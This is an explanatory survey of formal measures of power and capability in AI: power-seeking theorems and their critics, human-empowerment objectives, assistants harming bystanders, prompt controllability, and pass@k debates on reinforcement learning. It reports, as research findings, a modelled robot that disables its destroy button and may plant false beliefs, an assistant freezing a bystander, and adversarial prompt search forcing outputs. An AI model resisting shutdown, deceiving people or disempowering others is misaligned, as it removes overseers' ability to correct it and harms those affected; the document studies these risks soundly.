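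An action that leads to a state with more POWER also isn't always more likely to be optimal. In another of their graphs, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With uniformly distributed rewards, the second action is still optimal two thirds of the time, because the first is usually a detour.

The theorems assume a finite, fully observable environment and an exactly optimal policy. In a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) extended them to a wide range of other decision-making procedures in which changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the agent's choices.

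### The dispute over what the theorems show

Turner and colleagues wanted to clarify instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as money or staying alive, are useful for a wide range of goals. Some researchers infer from this claim that advanced AI systems will probably seek power over people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorems do not support that conclusion. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would disempower humanity to get it.

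Thorstad's most basic objection is that the theorems show only that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown and keep options open, which an agent could do in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with long horizons would gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that getting rid of humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

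Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move freely among them but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything in the two rooms, and by the same theorems most reward functions favour entering it. With uniform rewards and 99 states, Dreamland would have a POWER of 0.99, compared with 2/3 for the right-hand room.

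Thorstad sees two possible replies, each with a problem. One is that agents really would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make them harmless. The other is that agents would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want, even when the single state is shutdown. The calculation supports this, since Dreamland's POWER falls to 1/2, the same as shutdown's, if all 99 states share a single random reward.

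The strongest objection to treating the theorems as predictions is that an agent acts on its own values, so the choices it would make with shuffled values matter only if it could easily have had those values. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Of the 24 ways to assign four different values to these acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. This doesn't mean a normally raised person has a 75% chance of preferring crime, because neither a person's upbringing nor an AI system's training assigns values at random.

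Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this in their paper. They wrote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. But they added that it may be hard to find a reward function that avoids the bad incentives. Turner has since come to regard optimal policies as a misguided model of trained agents, but maintains that the theorems are informative about agents that plan with their own utility function.

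Whether training produces safe values is therefore an empirical question, and counting reward functions cannot answer it. As evidence, Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It said no and gave moral reasons, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act if it had the opportunity.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) falls between these positions. It concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but that this probably doesn't help much in predicting behaviour, except where an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

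These objections concern what agents will do, so they don't undermine POWER as a measure of what an agent could do, provided the user can defend the distribution over rewards.

### Attainable utility preservation

The attainable utility penalty, which generalised relative reachability from states to reward functions, predates POWER but also uses optimal values for many rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reasoned that a designer who specifies the wrong reward can correct it later, unless the agent has already done something irreversible. An agent that remains able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably remain able to pursue the right one too. In a later version of their method, attainable utility preservation, the agent receives its task reward *R* minus a penalty:

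*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the optimal value for the *i*th of *n* auxiliary reward functions after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Like relative reachability, this penalty detects changes that a single measure of size can miss. If an accident turned the precise agent into the noisy one, its POWER under uniform rewards would change by only 0.008, but the average absolute change in its optimal value would be about 0.11.

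Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent was rewarded for creating grey cells in marked areas. Disturbing green cells counted as a side effect but did not affect the reward. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward function, which a neural network had derived from random exploration without any information about green cells. In the version where new cells also appeared at random, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty.

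The method did less well in a task that involved removing red cells, where it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. When the experimenters made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty strength λ while the agent operates, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the optimal values with arbitrary scoring functions.

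## Human power: the chance of attaining each of many goals

POWER depends on a probability distribution over reward functions. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace this distribution with a list of goals a person might have. For each goal, they calculate how likely the person would be to attain it if the person pursued it. An AI system, which they call the robot, could then try to protect people's power without knowing what anyone wants.

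### One person's power

In this measure a goal is a set of states, and the person attains it by reaching any of them. The person's goal attainment *C*(*s*) in state *s* follows three rules:

- If *s* meets the goal, *C*(*s*) = 1.
- If *s* does not meet the goal and nothing can happen after it, *C*(*s*) = 0.
- Otherwise, *C*(*s*) is γ times the average of *C* over the possible next states.

The average uses the probabilities that result when this person pursues the goal, the robot follows its policy and other people pursue their own goals. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. Suppose a person has two turns to open the stiff door from earlier, which opens on nine pushes in ten. If γ is 0.9, goal attainment is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with one turn left and 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81) = 0.883 with two left. Without discounting, it would be 0.99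 with two left.

This measure uses a model of how people behave, whereas optimal value assumes the best available policy. Someone who would misread the instructions therefore has less power than someone who would follow them.

Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms about goal attainment. For example, goal attainment must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and until the person reaches the goal, it may depend only on its possible values one step later. Heitzig and Potham chose the discounted average because it is the simplest of the formulas that satisfy the axioms.

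The next step combines the goals into one number:

individual power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ, summed over all goals *g*

Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ *k* bits of power. Seven more axioms lead to this formula. Four of them produce the sum:

- All goals count alike.
- Power rises continuously as any goal becomes more attainable.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them gives more power.
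- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

The logarithm comes from requiring power to add up across unrelated activities, and the power function from requiring that discounting all goals equally never changes a ranking.

The remaining axiom, reliability, requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. Suppose a person has a 0.6 chance of attaining one goal and a 0.4 chance of attaining another. Under this axiom, power must rise if these chances become 0.8 and 0.2. If each chance is raised to an exponent of 1, their sum stays at 1. With an exponent of 2, the sum rises from 0.52 to 0.68, and with an exponent of ½ it falls from 1.41 to 1.34. Heitzig and Potham include the axiom because they hold that a choice between two certain outcomes gives a person more power than a choice between two coin tosses.

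### The exponent and the list of goals

If the goals are A, B and C and there is no discounting, the precise agent attains A and B with certainty and never attains C, so its power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit whatever the exponent. The noisy agent attains each goal with probability 0.8. Its power is higher than the precise agent's when the exponent is 1 (log₂ 2.4, or 1.26 bits) but lower when the exponent is 2 (log₂ 1.92, or 0.94 bits). The two agents have equal power when the exponent is about 1.82.

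The axioms allow any exponent ζ above 1, so they don't settle which of these agents has more power. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 for its symmetry. If a person can bring about any of *k* outcomes, their power is log₂ *k*. If chance alone picks one of the *k* with equal probability, their power is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*, which is −log₂ *k* when ζ is 2. This symmetry is a weak reason to rank one agent above another. With ζ = 2, the noisy agent would draw level if it hit its target about 81.6% of the time, which is more than it needs on POWER with uniform rewards but less than it needs on empowerment.

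The list of goals matters as much as the exponent. Suppose we add the goals "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C", each of which means avoiding the third outcome. The precise agent can attain each of these with certainty, and the noisy agent with probability 0.9. With an exponent of 1.5, the noisy agent has more power than the precise agent on the original list (1.10 bits against 1) but less on the longer one (2.24 bits against 2.32).

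Splitting a goal into versions also changes the result. If C comes in two versions and the noisy agent can attain either with probability 0.8, it scores higher even with an exponent of 2, with 1.36 bits against the other agent's 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest making every state in the robot's model a goal. The result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, as it does with relative reachability.

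### Combining many people's power

A robot that serves a population has to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power), summed over all people

where ξ is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. The formula gives most weight to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give *P* = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, *P* becomes negative however much power the other gains.

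This protection of a person's last choice between two options has a limit. With ξ = 1 and three people who have 1 bit each, reducing one to 0 bits and raising the other two to 3 bits increases *P* from about −0.58 to −0.32. In general, no gain to *k* other people who start with 1 bit can make up for the loss if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against any gains to 1,000 others therefore requires ξ of about 10. Adding a person with finite power always lowers *P*, even if nobody else is affected. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics to arise when the measure covers very large groups.

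Heitzig and Potham combine *P* over future times, giving later times less weight and penalising uneven power over time. A similar formula penalises uncertainty about which future will occur. The robot then chooses actions with higher long-term scores more often, but does not always choose the highest. They don't want it to maximise the score fully because their measure almost certainly misses something important about power, which the robot might then sacrifice.

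### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out what such a robot would do in several simple situations. If it can decide how many options to offer, it will limit the number, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In their model of human error, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where a higher β means a person chooses more accurately. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options, from which the person picks the intended one 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, these figures would fall to 17% and 1.5 bits. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would keep adding options.

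The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step by 1%. Obeying the first command gives a goal attainment of 0.89. Asking once for confirmation, and starting again if the person does not confirm, raises it to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay and the extra chances for error.

Less reassuringly, the robot will generally let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently end the help it provides. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power while the robot is active and 90 while it is not. If there is an appreciable chance that the person would destroy the robot, it disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working only if the chance that the person presses it at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11. This threshold falls as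 the robot's estimate of its own usefulness rises, so a robot that overestimated its usefulness would be harder to stop.

Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people coordinate, or that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. They are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when human power increases by their measure. They call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

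The experimental evidence is slight. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot in a small gridworld where a locked door separated one person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Because only one person was present, the experiment could not test how the robot would share power between people.

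### From attainment to empowerment

Goal attainment and empowerment can disagree, but there is a mathematical link between them. Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Heitzig establish it in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. The link is goal revelation, the average number of bits that an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the person is equally likely to have any of *N* goals, revelation is at most log₂ *N*. When no trajectory satisfies more than one goal, the quantities have a fixed order:

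floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information the person's actions actually carry ≤ empowerment

1. An observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. This guess is right at least as often as people attain their goals on average. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns that success rate into a minimum for revelation.
2. The goal can affect what happens only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey.
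3. Empowerment is the maximum over all ways of acting, including the way the person actually acts.

For the noisy agent, with an exponent of 1, all four quantities equal 0.66 bits. The precise agent can't attain C, so suppose it goes for A when its goal is C. Outcome B then identifies the goal, but after outcome A the goal could be either A or C. The floor is 0.33 bits, revelation and the information the agent's actions carry are both 0.92 bits, and empowerment is 1 bit.

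High individual power therefore guarantees some revelation and some empowerment, but neither guarantees any attainment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for empowerment with a person who has four goals, each of which is to enter a particular room, and three steps in which to act. There is also a board with seven switches. A robot can adopt either of two policies:

| Robot's policy | Possible trajectories | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
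|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, rooms closed | 8³ = 512 | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Rooms open, switches frozen | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches working, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step. With the rooms open, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of three steps, or enter none. A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the policy with working switches, even though it makes every goal unattainable. Adding switches or steps would increase the difference in empowerment between the two policies without limit.

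Their empowerment covers whole trajectories, but the usual version, which depends only on the final state, gives the same preference. After three steps the board can be in 64 configurations (6 bits), while the person can be in one of four rooms or outside them all (2.32 bits). The case depends on the list of goals being right. If the person cared about the pattern of switches, the first policy would no longer be worthless.

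The case against revelation uses two buttons. Each attains its labelled goal 90% of the time, and both fail in the same way otherwise. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal. If someone secretly swaps the wires, the observer still learns 0.9 bits because each goal still leads to a distinct result, but the person never attains their goal, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero. This assumes the person keeps trusting the labels. If they noticed the swap, they could press the other button and recover their power.

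Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments. Each had 50 states, in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, all of them goals. Averaged over all 50,000 states, empowerment was 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. The state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 58% of environments, and the state with the most revelation also had the highest floor in 42%. Chance would produce each match 2% of the time. Even when the highest-scoring states differed, they usually ranked close together. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation. But these environments had no irrelevant switches or swapped wires, which made agreement more likely.

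Individual power is hard to measure in a deployed system because it depends on what people would do if they had other goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second lower bound on revelation, which an operator can estimate from records of use and which allows goals to overlap. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often a trajectory would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. Suppose there are ten goals, people attain theirs 80% of the time, and an average trajectory satisfies two. The rates are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the lower bound is 1.2 bits. The operator still has to know which goal each person was pursuing. The bound is also positive if people attain their goals less often than chance, so the operator should check the success rate too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the bound for monitoring, because training a system to raise it would make it unreliable.

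### What a person can force

A person's chance of attaining a goal depends on what everyone else does. If a robot opens every door a person wants to go through, the person's power is high by this measure, even if the robot could stop helping at any moment. A stricter measure counts only what a person or group can bring about regardless of what others do.

*Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (Moulin and Peleg, 1982) studies this kind of power in committees. An effectivity function specifies which sets of outcomes each group can force the result into. To do this, the group needs one joint strategy that works whatever the others do. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) develops a formal logic for reasoning about this ability.

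In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Neither can force a match or a mismatch, but together they can choose either. If the second player always shows heads, the first player can attain either goal with certainty, which gives 1 bit of individual power. If the second player tosses a fair coin instead, each goal has a probability of ½ and, with an exponent of 2, the first player's power falls to −1 bit. In both cases, the first player still cannot force either goal regardless of what the second player does. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) uses a definition closer to individual power, in which a group can reach whatever is possible while the actions of everyone outside it stay fixed.

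Someone who can't force an outcome may still be able to prevent it. A voter with a veto can't pass a bill but can block it, while an ordinary voter may be able to do neither. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes four cases, in which a group can force either answer to a question, only yes, only no, or neither. Wang suggests that AI developers may want a confined AI system to be able to force neither answer on critical matters. A system that can't cause a breach but can guarantee that none occurs might still use that guarantee as leverage.

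All-or-nothing definitions can miss a great deal of influence. If chance counts as another player, the noisy agent meets Wang's standard on C because it can neither force C nor rule it out, even though it can make C 80% likely. The precise agent fails the standard because it can guarantee that C never happens.

The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure combines the two approaches. The robot assumes that a person plans for the worst action the robot has not ruled out, but it calculates the person's power from what the robot will actually do. This gives the robot a reason to make binding promises, because a person who can rely on them can plan better. To discourage dependence on the robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest that it should also account for some chance that it will break down or turn against people.

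### Assistants that empower their users

Other researchers have built assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment without having to work out what the person wants. In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed rules based on empowerment to replace Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, including one to keep people's empowerment high. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe several later systems, all of which use approximations. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues rewarded an assistant for increasing the variety of final states a person could reach. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues adapted the idea to larger problems by training an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on future states.

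Most of this work involves one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They generated 400 random layouts of a 25-square grid, in which a user and a bystander each walked to a series of goals while an assistant rearranged boxes. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective included the bystander.

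The researchers then measured how much information the bystander's next three actions carried about the resulting state, both with the trained assistant and with one that acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than the random one did.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
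|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost power in several ways. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because that would not have helped the user. In tests where the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, the version that inferred goals repeatedly did so when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment version had less reason to freeze the bystander because it calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random.

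These percentages count any loss of power, however small, so they do not measure how much power bystanders lost. The user and bystander also followed fixed planning rules, whereas real people might learn to work around an assistant. Still, the results show that an assistant can reduce someone's power even when its objective does not mention that person, and that giving the assistant more abilities does not always make such losses more common.

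Yang and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by training an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts they looked at, the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant increased it in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum weights the two people equally, but other weights are possible, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer to whose power should come first. An assistant would also need to know what each bystander could do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

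## Language models: what has been measured

Most of the tests described so far used small artificial worlds where researchers could list every state. A language model works with text, and there are too many possible texts to list. Researchers therefore have to sample, and what they can conclude depends on how they sample.

### What a prompter can make a model write

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each token that could come next. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applied control theory to language models by treating the model as the system being controlled and the prompt as the control signal. For a given passage that the prompter can't change, the reachable set contains every output that some added prompt can produce.

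These tests measure how much power a prompter has over the model, rather than what the model can do to the world. A program that only repeated its instructions would be perfectly controllable but could do almost nothing else. In Abel and colleagues' terms, the tests concern the model's plasticity.

Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, always taking the model's most probable next token. Each trial combined a passage from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a target token. A search algorithm looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the model produce the target next. How often it succeeded depended on the target:

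- the token that really came next in the article: over 97% of trials
- one of the 75 tokens that the model itself rated most likely: at least 85%
- a token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking: about 46%, for Falcon-7b

In the last test, among the tokens that the search could reach, those the model had ranked low did not need longer prompts than those it had ranked higher. Four prompt tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A prompter may therefore be able to obtain an output even when the model gives it a low probability.

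Every success identifies a point in the prompter's capability set. A failure doesn't prove that a target is unreachable, because the search may have missed a prompt that works, so the percentages are lower limits. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit for self-attention, the component through which tokens in a model exchange information. The fixed passage pulls the component's output in some direction, and the amount of pull a prompt can counteract is limited in proportion to its number of tokens. If the passage pulls too strongly away from the target, no prompt of that length can reach it. But the theorem covers one layer and a real model has many, so it doesn't show how many of the other 54% of targets were unreachable.

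In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied whole replies in conversations of several turns. They measured a property of each reply, such as its length or formality, and divided the possible values into bins. They then sent the model random requests and recorded which bins the replies landed in. If a bin receives a fraction *p* of replies, the chance that *m* requests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With *N* such bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. For ten bins, 104 requests are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every bin that receives at least 5% of replies. This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the model works.

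In one experiment, an automated user asked for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal. A level of formality counted as controllable if the user could obtain it from at least 90% of starting texts. After five turns, the full range was not controllable for any of three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B). When the first request included five examples, the full range was controllable for the Qwen and Gemma models. The models often overshot the requested level instead of settling on it.

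A model could cover the full range of formality in its stories while always writing the opposite of what users request. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compare each reply with the request. Without examples, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for picking levels at random.

These guarantees hold only for the kinds of request the experimenter sampled. An optimiser might still find ten strange tokens that reach a bin ordinary requests never reach. Sampling therefore suits questions about ordinary users, while Bhargava and colleagues' search is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

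### Which problems a model can solve

Other research measures the model's own abilities by counting the problems it can solve. One attempt at each problem is a poor measure, because models usually choose tokens partly at random and may succeed on a later try. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the chance of solving a single problem at least once as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the probability that each attempt succeeds. When *p* is 1%, the chance is 47% for 64 attempts and 92% for 256.

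In 2025, results on this measure started a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and successful answers become more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models, the same models before this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

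Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering it over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Average success then rises from 5% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from 99% to 50% with 100 attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies problems like these, which a model rarely solves before training, as the ones at risk.

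Yue and colleagues concluded that training helped models find solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. On a set of competition problems, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses don't explain this result, because the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. By contrast, models that learned from a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than their base model at every number of attempts.

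Later results differ on whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles that a model never fully solved in 128 attempts and solved completely after training in stages. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that had gone unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard training lost 6.3% of problems and gained 5.4%, so neither set of solved problems includes the other.

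Part of the difficulty is that a model learns from its own successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if no attempt at a problem succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce. The model may need outside help, such as a graded series of easier problems, before it can start learning.

### Agents that use tools

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, asked whether Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds for agents that can search for information. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", an agent must find the director's name before looking up the nationality, so repeating a single search many times won't help. Zhai and colleagues therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds when each run allows up to *T* rounds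 of searching.

An agent's capability boundary is the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited runs. Training expands capability if it adds a problem to this set, and improves efficiency if it only raises the success rate on problems already in the set.

The experiment compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two copies of it trained on the same 200 questions. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and the other was trained to imitate expert solutions. Each version made 64 runs at each of 100 problems of each type, with up to five searches per run except in mathematics. The table gives the number of problems each version solved at least once, and the problems that reinforcement learning gained and lost relative to the base model.

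| Type of problem | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On dependent searches, the reinforced agent's success rate was slightly lower than the base agent's with one run (33.5% against 36.3%) but four percentage points higher with 64 runs. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do when a task requires them to combine steps.

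The numbers are too small to strongly support that conclusion. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search task gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The changes in the mathematics row suggest how noisy the results are, since three problems changed in each direction although the training included no mathematics. The evidence is stronger for the comparison with imitation. On dependent searches, the reinforced agent solved nine problems that the imitating agent did not, while the imitating agent solved only one that the reinforced agent did not. All of these results come from one small model, which searched only ten paragraphs per question.

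The experiments also measured a narrower set than the boundary as defined, because they counted only problems solved within 64 runs. A problem that the base agent solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of being missing from that set. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible answer some probability, so with unlimited runs it would eventually answer any of these questions correctly. The boundary as defined would therefore contain all of them even before training, and training could not add any. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, noting that picking tokens at random would solve anything given an astronomical number of attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, adds that standard reinforcement learning cannot create outputs whose starting probability is exactly zero.

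There is also no natural point at which to stop adding runs. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives that, under mild assumptions about how difficulty varies, the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of the number of attempts. If the power is one half, for example, each fourfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share but never brings it to zero.

Zhai and colleagues think training shifted probability towards strategies the base agent already had, which is a more modest explanation of the gains than "expansion" suggests. In the five dependent-search problems that only the reinforced agent solved, the base agent could find the right first paragraph but failed to use it properly for the second search.

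In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on four other benchmarks, including programming and database tasks. Trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, provided each run allowed enough turns. With few turns, the lead shrank and sometimes reversed. When the researchers put both versions in the same situations, the trained agent chose the better next action in only 47% of cases in a programming task and 43% in a navigation game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, these figures rose to 67% and 66%.

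Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained agent's individual actions were fairly probable under the base model, but its complete runs were very improbable. An agent that takes each of 20 necessary steps with probability one half will complete all of them about once in a million runs. Training can therefore make a long task achievable in practice without adding any new actions.

### Estimating a language model's empowerment

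Counting solved problems requires a list of problems. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, wanted a measure that did not, and proposed that empowerment would track an agent's average reward over many goals. Their method, EELMA, works from records of what agents did:

1. From each run, take an observation, the agent's next action, and another observation from a random number of steps later.
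2. Convert these texts into short lists of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" come out nearly the same.
3. Train a network to pick the real later observation out of a batch of others, once using only the current observation and once using the action as well.
4. Average the difference between the two scores. The more the action helps the network identify what came later, the higher the estimate.

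Song and colleagues call the result effective empowerment, the information the agent's actions carry when it behaves as it normally does. It is not a maximum, so if the precise agent always goes for B, its effective empowerment is zero instead of 1 bit.

Two text games, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, are small enough to calculate exact values directly. In these games, the estimates ranked states much as the exact values did (correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). Effective empowerment also rose and fell with reward when the researchers changed the model, its memory or its instructions. Removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. In harder versions of both games, it fell further below the theoretical maximum.

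The web-browsing test used WebArena, a set of imitation websites with realistic tasks. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all now well behind the best models, on four sites. On three of them, the correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, though each figure is based on only four models. On the fourth, a shopping site, empowerment and reward had no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for simpler measures such as the number of different pages an agent visited.

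In these comparisons, an agent earned less reward the longer it took, which affects how the agents rank. On the imitation Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini 5%, yet o3 had the lower estimated empowerment (0.39 bits against 0.42). Estimated empowerment would look like a worse guide to performance if the comparisons counted only whether an agent completed its tasks.

The problem of controllable trivia also appears in measurements of real systems, where some high scores came from control over things that didn't help with the task. In 41% of its Reddit runs, the Qwen model visited outside websites, including the real Reddit, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it finish the task. In a customer-service test where all the models nearly always failed, the smaller ones scored higher because they invented many invalid commands and received many different error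 messages.

A more promising use is spotting important moments. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find and enter a username and password itself. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. A monitor could in principle flag such steps without a list of what to look for. But these figures are approximations, since true mutual information is never negative.

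### Solved once and solved reliably

Repeating the same prompt 64 times samples one policy 64 times. More runs would still describe a single point in the model's capability set, and pass@k identifies the outcomes that have a noticeable probability at that point. Other prompts, or more effort from the model, might produce other points, so the "capability boundary" found this way doesn't bound the capability set. EELMA's estimates also describe how an agent behaves, not the size of the set it could choose from.

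The two imaginary agents show that pass@k can be a very poor measure of what an agent could do. If the noisy agent aims at A 64 times, it will land on C at least once with probability 99.9%, so C would count as solved. But it reached C only by missing A, which is no evidence that it can bring about C reliably. If the precise agent always aims at B, pass@k can also fail to detect its ability to bring about A.

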